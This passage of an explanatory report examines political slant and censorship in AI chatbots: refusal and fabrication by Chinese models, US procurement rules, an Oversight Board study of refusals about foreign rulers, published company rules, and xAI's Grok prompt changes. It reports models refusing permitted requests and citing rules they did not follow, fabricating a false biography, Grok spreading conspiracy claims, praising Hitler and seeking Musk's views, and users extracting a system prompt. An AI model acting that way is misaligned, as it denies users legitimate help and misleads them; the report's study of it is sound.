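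When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and 2.8% (a version of Llama 2 that its makers call "uncensored"). The researchers counted refusals by looking for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I do not have". This method agreed with human readers over 90% of the time, so a rate as low as 2.8% is unreliable, but counting errors could hardly explain a gap of 30 or 60 points.

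A model can also withhold information while appearing to answer. Pan and Xu found three ways in which replies did this:

- **Refutation.** Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that there was no official information in China identifying Wei as one, and added that everyone should obey the law.
- **Avoidance.** Asked about internet censorship, a model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".
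- **Fabrication.** The false biography of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese nuclear scientist belongs here.

The invented biography is more likely than a refusal to mislead a user who knows nothing about Liu, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

The figures for accuracy are less clear than those for refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the GPT range, at about 8%. But Baichuan refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong. If the 8% is a share of all its replies, about one in five of the answers it gave was completely inaccurate.

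Some refusals affected people who weren't asking about politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. The researchers sent their questions through developer interfaces, so the refusal rates don't include other ways the chatbots' websites might block a topic. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, it responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject and then erasing the conversation from the user's history.

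### Is regulation the cause?

Gaps in the training text or different customer tastes, rather than regulation, could explain the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu cite the two results described earlier as evidence against both explanations. Asking in English reduced refusals much less than switching to an American model did, and the difference between Chinese and American models mostly disappeared on the 30 less sensitive questions.

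The comparison with less sensitive questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose these topics by judgement, then checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. Subjects that are easy to find on Baidu are probably also common in Chinese training text, so a lack of training text on the sensitive subjects could produce the same pattern. A company that feared angry patriotic customers more than the CAC would also refuse only the sensitive questions. The language comparison is better evidence, because changing the language at least changes the kind of text a model is likely to draw on.

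ChatGLM allows a rough comparison of Chinese models from before and after the Measures. Pan and Xu used a version released before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models and gave the longest answers of the four. This is consistent with the Measures making companies more cautious, but ChatGLM came out of academic research, and its makers may have cared less about political risk. China was also censoring the internet long before 2023, so even ChatGLM's makers weren't free to publish whatever they liked.

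Pan and Xu acknowledge that none of this proves causation, because they compared different models instead of following the same one before and after a change in the law. Regulation still seems the most likely main cause, because the refused subjects closely match what the government is known to suppress.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The American rules began with a complaint about "woke" bias in AI models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. As one example of this bias, the order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them.

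The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The order describes DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

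These principles can conflict. Researchers have published a great deal on unconscious bias, some of it disputed, and a truthful answer would describe both the findings and the disputes. An agency could see that answer as honest or as the "incorporation" of a concept the order condemns. The order also defines neutrality oddly, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma.

The ban on slanted design is narrower than the title suggests. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. A left lean that a model picked up from ordinary web pages isn't intentional, so it wouldn't break this part of the rule. A company could also meet the demand for openness by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so publishing the rules it already uses might be enough.

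### What sellers must disclose

Russell Vought (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum known as M-26-04. He directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending. The memorandum repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI".

Since 11 December 2025, federal agencies have had to include terms about the principles in every new request to buy a language model. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

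Agencies must ask the seller for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback. Large developers already publish most of this. None of it requires the seller to measure political slant.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it, for example because the public will use the chatbot. It can request the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, and the results of the seller's bias tests. It can also ask about any training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". A company selling a version of Qwen would have to explain what it had done to satisfy China's Measures. The literal wording also covers changes made for the European Union or California.

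The requirements exempt national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. They also exempt models that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork, and models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, although agencies should examine the open-source models before using them. Many of the best-known Chinese models are free to download, so the question about foreign rules may not come up in the cases where it would be most useful. Other security rules may still keep those models off government computers.

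### How agencies applied the order in 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) writes the principles into the department's contracts. Its clause, issued in May, is stricter than the order in one respect. By default, a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", even if nobody intended it to, so an accidental left lean could break the contract.

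If the department finds a serious bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost. If the contractor doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause doesn't apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because the department hasn't yet worked out how to apply it to research.

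The contractor runs the bias tests and gives the department a summary on request. The clause describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which doesn't make clear who writes them. The department's guidance to its staff mentions independent testing, but the clause doesn't require an outside tester.

The main weakness of the American rules is that sellers assess their own models. The comparison of the Washington Post's test with its replication showed that the same model can look heavily slanted or nearly balanced depending on the choice of questions and the length of the answers. A seller can therefore pick questions that its model passes, without faking anything. Requiring several sellers to take the same test would make that harder.

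The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has had more trouble. In March it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for all contracts involving "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, questioned whether the clause was practical or enforceable and warned that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the government market. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a heavily revised version that GSA released for comment in June. The revised clause's title refers only to data in language models, not to AI systems in general.

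A separate proposal would apply to more than government purchases. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which protects consumers, asked for comments on a policy statement about companies that "distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". The commission argues that this could count as deceiving customers, which is already illegal. It also suggests that federal law may override state laws that conflict with this approach, and names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as one that appears to make companies alter their models' answers.

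In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their objection is stronger against the FTC's proposal than it would be against the purchasing rules, since a government has to choose what to buy for its own offices. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, adds that all but one of the commission's examples of distortion are hypothetical.

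### Comparing the rules

The table sets out what each rule demands and what can happen to a company that breaks it.

| Rule | What it compels | Whom it binds | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Core socialist values and no banned content | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Assessment before release, then fines or closure |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Clean training sources, at least 90% acceptable output, and both refusals and answers | The same companies, as a recommended standard | Testing that supports the filing process |
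| Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Truth-seeking, neutrality and disclosure | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Loss of the contract and, under the order, the cost of removing the system |
| Energy Department clause | No systematic political lean by default, and regular bias tests | Its AI contractors, except those running laboratories | Withheld payment, suspension or termination |
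| FTC proposal | No hidden ideological steering that deceives customers | AI companies selling to American consumers | Existing law against deception, if the commission adopts the proposal |

China's rules are far more likely than American ones to change what ordinary users read. A Chinese company that fails the assessment can't lawfully launch a public chatbot in its own country, whereas an American company can turn down a federal contract and still sell its chatbot to everyone else.

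The American order could still affect ordinary users if developers prefer to maintain one model for all customers. There's little sign of that so far. The Washington Post found in June 2026, almost a year after the order, that several leading chatbots often gave only left-leaning arguments. It tested the public versions, though, and a government version could have different instructions.

Both governments also use terms that are hard to define. A company can't be sure what harms China's image or what an American official will regard as an ideological dogma, so the safest course is to avoid more than the rules require. Changes made out of caution would be hard to trace to any particular rule.

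### Refusing to criticise other countries' rulers

Laws against criticising a ruler may also affect models whose developers and users live elsewhere. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms.

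The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026, it asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each place, such as the president or the government as a whole. It also asked for opinions about the targets and for material that justified or joked about violence against them. It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 replies. The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia, where such flyers and limericks are legal.

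On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive group of countries and 14% of those about the permissive group. The eight American models alone averaged roughly 34% and 16%, so DeepSeek's two models didn't create this difference. The models refused requests for opinions and violent material at about the same rate for both groups.

The models varied widely. The Board's text gives both figures for eight of them.

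| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A table about Taiwan elsewhere in the Board's report conflicts with some of these numbers. For instance, it shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of the requests about Taiwan, but according to the text it refused none. Somebody probably mixed up the labels, because the table matches the text if you swap the Google rows with the DeepSeek rows and the two OpenAI rows with each other. This doesn't affect the overall averages, but the table's figures for individual companies may be wrong.

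Some models justified their refusals with rules they didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, once explaining that it couldn't criticise Xi "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about the King of Thailand, citing the country's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarch a crime. The Board warns that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it refused.

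Differences in the requests may explain why this seems to conflict with Pan and Xu's finding that American models almost never refuse questions about Chinese politics. Explaining who Liu Xiaobo was is a factual task, whereas people could use a protest flyer in the street and might be arrested for it. The models in the Board's study were more willing to write limericks than flyers, which also suggests that the prospect of a protest made a difference.

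### Why American models might do this

Safety training is one plausible cause of these refusals. A developer that trains a model not to endanger users may end up with one that won't help anybody protest against a harsh government, even someone living safely in Brisbane. When the models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. They were also less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, so the refusals don't seem to come from a bias in favour of those governments. DeepSeek is an exception, since both its models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese.

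Another possible explanation for the refusals is the training text. The English-language web has many jokes about Trump and King Charles but few about King Sihamoni of Cambodia, and much of its text about the Thai monarchy is about people imprisoned for insulting it. A model could learn from this that jokes about the Cambodian or Thai king are unusual or dangerous. Fortune (2026) mentions the Board's results alongside the evidence that state media in training text makes models friendlier to Beijing, but state media alone would not easily explain refusals in English about Thailand, Turkey and Saudi Arabia.

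Companies may also be protecting themselves. Most of the developers in the study tell users to obey local laws, and a cautious company might train its model to do the same. The Board found no evidence that any government had asked for these refusals, but its method couldn't have detected such a request. The report leaves the cause open. Suzor, who helped lead it, goes further in *An Export We Don't Want*, calling it the "clear implication" that models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries.

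The results for Taiwan make a direct link between refusals and speech laws less convincing, especially because the study covered only ten places. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, higher than one of the restrictive places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. The model may have treated Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China, regardless of its speech laws.

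A single company policy doesn't explain the results well either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. If Google had decided to shield foreign rulers from criticism, both models would probably have refused some requests. The difference more likely comes from how Google trained each model, and it suggests that a developer can avoid these refusals without leaving the market or breaking any law that applies to it.

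## Company rules and interventions by owners

One Gemini model wrote limericks about foreign rulers while another refused, and no law explains the difference. Companies make many such choices without announcing them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published rules that cover political answers. xAI has also publicly changed Grok's instructions several times, so we can sometimes compare a known change with what Grok wrote afterwards.

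### What three companies tell their models about politics

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a long statement of how they should behave. It describes rewarding a model during training for responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. OpenAI trains its models towards a similar document, the Model Spec, but admits its products don't yet fully follow it. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which it can change without retraining the model.

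*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) aims for a model "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should also make the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked. The constitution doesn't list the exceptions or specify which country's political spectrum it means.

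Anthropic had these aims before 2026. It had trained Claude since early 2024 on traits such as avoiding strong partisan stances where reasonable people can disagree, so comparing Claude before and after the constitution wouldn't reveal much about the effect of having such rules.

OpenAI (2025) gives more detail, with sample answers. Its models must not steer users towards an agenda, including by selective emphasis or by refusing to discuss controversial topics. On a moral question such as euthanasia, a model should describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should, however, say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

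The Model Spec also asks models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is difficult because acceptance depends on whom you count. For example, most governments do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state, but few people there want Beijing to govern them.

Two of OpenAI's samples deal with other cultures. In OpenAI's view, a model asked about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, should explain why communities value it and mention criticism on human rights grounds, without concluding that modern courts ought to replace it. A model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 "protests and massacre" and China's censorship of the subject. The rejected answers include an apology much like the one on DeepSeek's website and a description of the square's ceremonies and monuments. OpenAI calls its approach objective,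 but it would probably be illegal for a chatbot in China to give the approved answer.

xAI's instructions are shorter. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, followed the changes to them in July 2025. For controversial questions, Grok 4 had to search for sources representing all sides and assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". The first half of this rule would fit in either of the other companies' documents. The second half tells the model which sources to doubt before it has read them.

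The closest Chinese counterpart to these documents is probably the national standard for generative AI. It applies to every company, so it can't explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen sometimes answer differently.

### One question under different rules

OpenAI approves two answers to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the model says it has no opinion but offers to present various perspectives. In the other, it calls the topic complex, gives the main argument on each side and asks what the user thinks.

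On 15 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt that requires responses to come from "your independent analysis" and tells Grok to "provide your own reasoned perspective" when asked about its preferences. A model following this line would probably answer differently, by saying whether it supports affirmative action. Both companies could call their answer unbiased, but OpenAI would mean that the model took no side, while xAI would mean that it chose one without deferring to anybody.

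Anthropic's rule is less clear when a user asks for Claude's opinion, because the rule discourages unsolicited ones. The comparison with professionals suggests that Claude should still usually keep its view to itself.

The answer can change again if another business has built a chatbot on the model. In another OpenAI example, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The approved reply to the same question then starts with "No" and calls the policy "inherently contradictory". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It doesn't allow outside businesses to introduce such a bias where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT. Anthropic also lets businesses switch off balanced answers, for example to help people practise debating. A published promise of neutrality may therefore not cover the chatbot on another company's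 website, even if it uses the same model.

### Grok's first two prompt changes

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traces xAI's troubles to February 2025, when users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network Musk owns, and then asked to see its reasoning. The reasoning contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

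Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed the change on an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk wasn't involved and that the company had reversed it. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump in tests that April, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects that xAI had other ways of steering the model, such as further training. Grok's searches may also have been returning different posts and articles. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for more openness about such methods.

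Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began answering questions about baseball, cartoons and a picture of a dog by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory Musk had helped to spread. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing the prompts.

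Grok sometimes claimed it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. But when a user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, it called the claim of genocide "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had described it as "imagined". The instruction evidently affected the subject of Grok's replies more than the position it took.

The next day, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that about six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the same change, because the new prompt reportedly included an instruction to doubt mainstream narratives in general. That is plausible, but the evidence includes Grok's account of its prompt, which Grok could have made up. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

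### The Hitler posts and the searches for Musk's views

In June, a user complained about Grok's statement that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be more deadly. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. One user replied that second-hand smoke isn't real.

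Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added the rule about biased media and told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then cited the conservative Heritage Foundation when it told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

On 8 July, Grok recommended Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people blamed the line about political incorrectness, but xAI blamed an update that had brought back old instructions by mistake. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

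xAI said that it had found the cause through ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and testing the model again. Willison quotes the three lines it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. These lines would explain why Grok matched the hatred in the posts around it. Ablation is a good way to find the cause, but xAI's statement didn't include any results. The company also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since an accident with old instructions is less embarrassing than a fault in the new ones.

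Grok 4 came out the next day and soon showed a different problem. When a user asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, it searched for Musk's posts before answering. Willison found nothing in the system prompt telling it to do this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what Musk or the company had said so that it could agree with them.

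The Decoder found the same behaviour on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango. In tests by the news agency AFP, reported by SpaceDaily, Grok didn't cite Musk for most questions, but its answer about the New York mayoral election included a concern that one candidate's proposals might conflict with "Elon's vision".

An owner's opinions can therefore affect a model's answers even if nobody has instructed it to follow them. Reading the published prompt wouldn't have revealed the problem. xAI responded with the line about independent analysis, in which it also told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

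In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated it with adversarial prompts. This episode is much weaker evidence of intervention than the earlier ones, because there is no known change to Grok's instructions to compare with its answers.

### Trying the old prompts again

Individual replies can mislead, because people share the strangest ones. The New York Times ran a more systematic test, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters used Grok's developer interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates.

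By 11 July, the prompts had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy. Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it wrote that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

The results on social questions are less clear. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion and discrimination, while heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that its answers on social issues moved further left. Both could be true, and in either case xAI's instructions didn't move all of Grok's politics in the direction Musk seemed to want.

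A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The system prompt is therefore the most likely cause of the slant in the public version. The test would be stronger if we knew the underlying model had stayed the same throughout. It also couldn't recreate the posts surrounding a question on X, and those posts mattered a great deal in the Hitler episode.

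Some of the changes were brief. heise online reports that the first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. An audit of Grok on 9 July might have found a different slant from one a week later.

Musk's complaints about Grok sometimes came just before a change in its answers. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer then became "low fertility rates", one of Musk's concerns. The timing makes an intervention likely, though the report doesn't identify which instruction changed.

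### How much control a system prompt gives

The Grok cases show that a few sentences can change what a deployed model writes, but they don't show that a company can get the change it wants. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory claims about the effects of such instructions. In some studies, stating values explicitly made unsafe answers less common. In others, models followed the values their developers had built in more reliably than values added through a prompt.

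Neumann and colleagues warn that governments may get a "false sense of control" from regulating the text of prompts. For example, American agencies can now ask sellers for their system prompts. Seeing those prompts would have helped an agency notice the February instruction about Musk and Trump, but not Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions.

We also can't tell from Grok how often companies intervene. People notice within hours when a chatbot praises Hitler on a public website, but an instruction that made its answers slightly more favorable to tariffs might go unnoticed for years. Interventions at xAI are also easier to spot because its owner complains about the model in public and the company has published its prompts since May 2025. A more secretive company could make just as many changes without the public learning of any.

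### Gemini's diverse Vikings

Google's best-known mistake of this kind came in February 2024, when people asked Gemini for images of the American Founding Fathers, Vikings, popes and German soldiers from 1943, and it showed people of several races. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google executive, explained that the company had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where that variety was clearly wrong.

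The rule had a sensible purpose, which was to correct for cultural defaults when a request left details unspecified. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog hasn't specified a race, and a model that always draws a white man has a cultural default. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 implies something about the soldier's appearance, and Gemini applied the rule to requests like that too.

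President Trump's order on "woke AI" treats these pictures as an example of ideology overriding accuracy. Google chose to promote diversity, but its explanation suggests that it didn't intend to misrepresent history. A rule with the opposite politics could have the same technical fault. Google didn't publish the instruction or test results with and without it, so outsiders have less evidence about this case than about Grok.

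### Arya's declared ideology

Gab is much more open than Google about the politics it wants its chatbot, Arya, to express. In April 2024, users got Arya to print its system prompt. The prompt described Arya as impartial, then instructed it to believe that climate change is a scam, that the 2020 American election was rigged and that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated.

Yet in the Washington Post's test two years later, Arya still often gave only left-wing arguments. Gab may have changed its instructions by then, and a list of beliefs about climate change and elections offers little guidance on many other policies. If Gab built Arya on another company's model, as small firms often do, some of that model's tendencies probably remained. People who choose Arya know what Gab intends, but they can't reliably predict a particular answer from that.

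### What the people who build models believe

Surveys of AI researchers are mostly about AI. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers whom they trusted to manage AI. The researchers trusted international and scientific organisations far more than they trusted Facebook or national militaries. These answers may hint at the researchers' politics, but they don't show their views on issues such as abortion or taxes.

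Donations show party loyalty more clearly. WIRED found in 2020 that employees of six large technology companies, including Google's parent company and Microsoft, had given nearly 20 times as much to Joe Biden's campaign as to Donald Trump's. But many employees never donate, and most donors have no part in training language models.

Party loyalty can also hide important differences. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology founders and executives for a study published in 2019. They found strong support for redistribution and liberal social policies, but opposition to regulating business. If leaders like these passed on their own views, their models might write text that is left-wing on taxes but sceptical of labour laws, a pattern that a single left–right score would miss.

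Researchers' nationality seems to be an even worse guide to what a model writes. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. If researchers simply passed on the outlook of the country where they studied, American companies' models would defend Beijing's policies far more often than they do.

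Musk's difficulties with Grok are further evidence against a simple link between an owner's politics and a model's answers. Few owners have stated their politics so openly or complained so often about a model's answers, yet American readers ranked Grok as the most left-leaning model in one test that summer.

Staff opinions could still have effects that these broad comparisons miss. A handful of employees may write the guidelines for raters or choose the example answers, and Bhatia and colleagues showed that changing the examples can quickly change a model's stance on immigration. But nobody has traced the political opinions of identified staff through the examples they wrote to the answers of a finished model.

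Researchers could test this link directly by asking Democratic and Republican employees to write answers to the same few thousand prompts under the same guidelines, then training copies of one base model on each set. Readers who didn't know which model was which could rate the models' answers for slant. If the two models differed, staff opinions would be a possible cause of slant in commercial products. To show that staff opinions had caused slant in Claude or ChatGPT, researchers would also need the company's records of who wrote and approved the training examples, and an independent measure of those people's politics.

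## Ways to document and counter the slant

Outsiders can't tell whose opinions shaped Claude or ChatGPT because the companies keep the relevant records private. Developers could publish more about how they build their models and try to reduce the slant. Both are easier with some idea of what a model without a slant would look like, but researchers disagree about whether one could exist.

### Is neutrality a workable aim?

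Buyl and colleagues argue that "neutral" has no agreed meaning, because each culture and ideology defines it differently. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks a democracy should let opposing views compete openly instead of looking for a neutral position above them. On this view, it's healthy that Gemini and Grok describe politicians differently, as long as people know about it and no single company dominates the market. They would rather have regulators require openness about design choices and prevent monopolies than enforce neutrality, because a government could abuse a neutrality rule. The one-sided definition of neutrality in President Trump's order on "woke AI" illustrates this danger.

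Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept that a moderate answer is still a political position and that staying out of a conflict often helps the stronger side. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality is a matter of degree. An answer on the death penalty that gives good arguments for both sides is closer to neutral than one that only argues for abolition, even if nobody can say what a perfectly neutral answer would be. They describe eight ways to get closer to neutrality, each with a drawback.

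| Approach | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The model gives a related fact instead of an answer | It can confuse the user or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model gives every reasonable view | Long answers and false balance |
| Labelled answers | The model takes a side and says so | The slant can still influence the reader |
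| Uniform treatment | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It ignores what a particular user wants |
| Matching the user | The model adopts each user's own slant | It reinforces what people already believe |
| System disclosure | The developer publishes the model's overall slant | The slant remains |
| Variety between models | Differently slanted models compete | Users may get contradictory answers |

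Some of these approaches conflict. In the Princeton study of the American midterms, ChatGPT's memory moved its answers slightly towards each user's own party. This shift serves the aim of matching the user but not the aim of treating everybody alike. A promise of neutrality is therefore vague unless the company says which aim it means.

Fisher and colleagues also decided which kind of response they wanted for each of several types of question, then tested four models. GPT-4o did best overall. It gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side without flagging it on 20.8%. But GPT-4o also labelled the replies, including its own, and a small check by two people found only 75% agreement. A good result may also depend on the instructions, as the Washington Post's results for a newer OpenAI model did.

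Buyl and colleagues' concern also applies to reasonable pluralism, because somebody must decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Fisher and colleagues reply that a varied market doesn't exist yet, since most models lean left, and that people tend to prefer models that agree with them. They also cite evidence that a slanted model can influence people who know about its slant.

Approximate neutrality seems the more practical aim for a single chatbot, because someone who asks only one gains little from others with different politics. A company can try to make its chatbot present both sides of a dispute about values without a government defining balance for everyone, and it can publish its rules and test results for critics to check.

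### What developers disclose

Data statements are one of several established ways for developers to describe what went into a model. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed them in 2018 to describe whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. A data statement could show, for example, that most of the raters were American graduates. Ryan and colleagues found that most datasets of human ratings lack this information.

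Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, summarise a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A card can include results from a test of political slant, but the developer decides whether to run one and which questions to ask.

Published rules show what a company wants from its model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes them as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. They help people spot a gap between the company's stated aim and the model's answers, but they don't show how large that gap is.

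The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, developers must list the main types of source, and large developers must also list the top 10% of scraped website domains by amount of content. The template doesn't cover how the text leans politically. A list of websites could also miss a lot of state propaganda, since Waight and colleagues found most of the copied text outside official sites.

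Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would report a model's slant on several dimensions, such as economic policy and attitudes to the establishment. It would also describe the training data and the people who rated or tested the model. They suggest separate labels for different countries and languages, and leave open who would design them. A label would also need to show how much the scores change with the wording of the questions.

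### Predicting an answer about a disputed border

Suppose a reader wants to know how a model will answer the question "Is Arunachal Pradesh part of India?" India governs the region as a state, and China claims most of it as part of Tibet. To predict the answer, the reader would need to know:

- which countries and languages the model's text about the dispute came from, and what the developer filtered out
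- what the example answers and the instructions to raters said about disputed territory
- whether the rules go by who controls the land, which claim most governments recognise, or the law where the user lives
- which laws or output filters restrict the answer, and in which countries
- whether the answer changes with the prompt language, the user's location or the system prompt
- what the model actually answered in repeated tests, in English, Hindi and Chinese at least

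OpenAI's documents cover only part of this list. The company keeps its training text secret, and the Model Spec's rule about weighing views by acceptance and evidence doesn't specify whose acceptance counts here. Counting people would produce nearly a tie, since India and China each have about 1.4 billion. OpenAI also tests its models for political bias, but an overall score wouldn't show what a model writes about one border.

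The open model OLMo 3 does better on the first two points, because its developer publishes the pre-training text, the example answers and the preference data. A reader could search all three for Arunachal Pradesh but still couldn't reliably predict what the model would say about it, because nobody knows exactly how a given mix of documents affects an answer. Answers in Hindi or Chinese would be especially hard to predict, since the text is almost entirely English.

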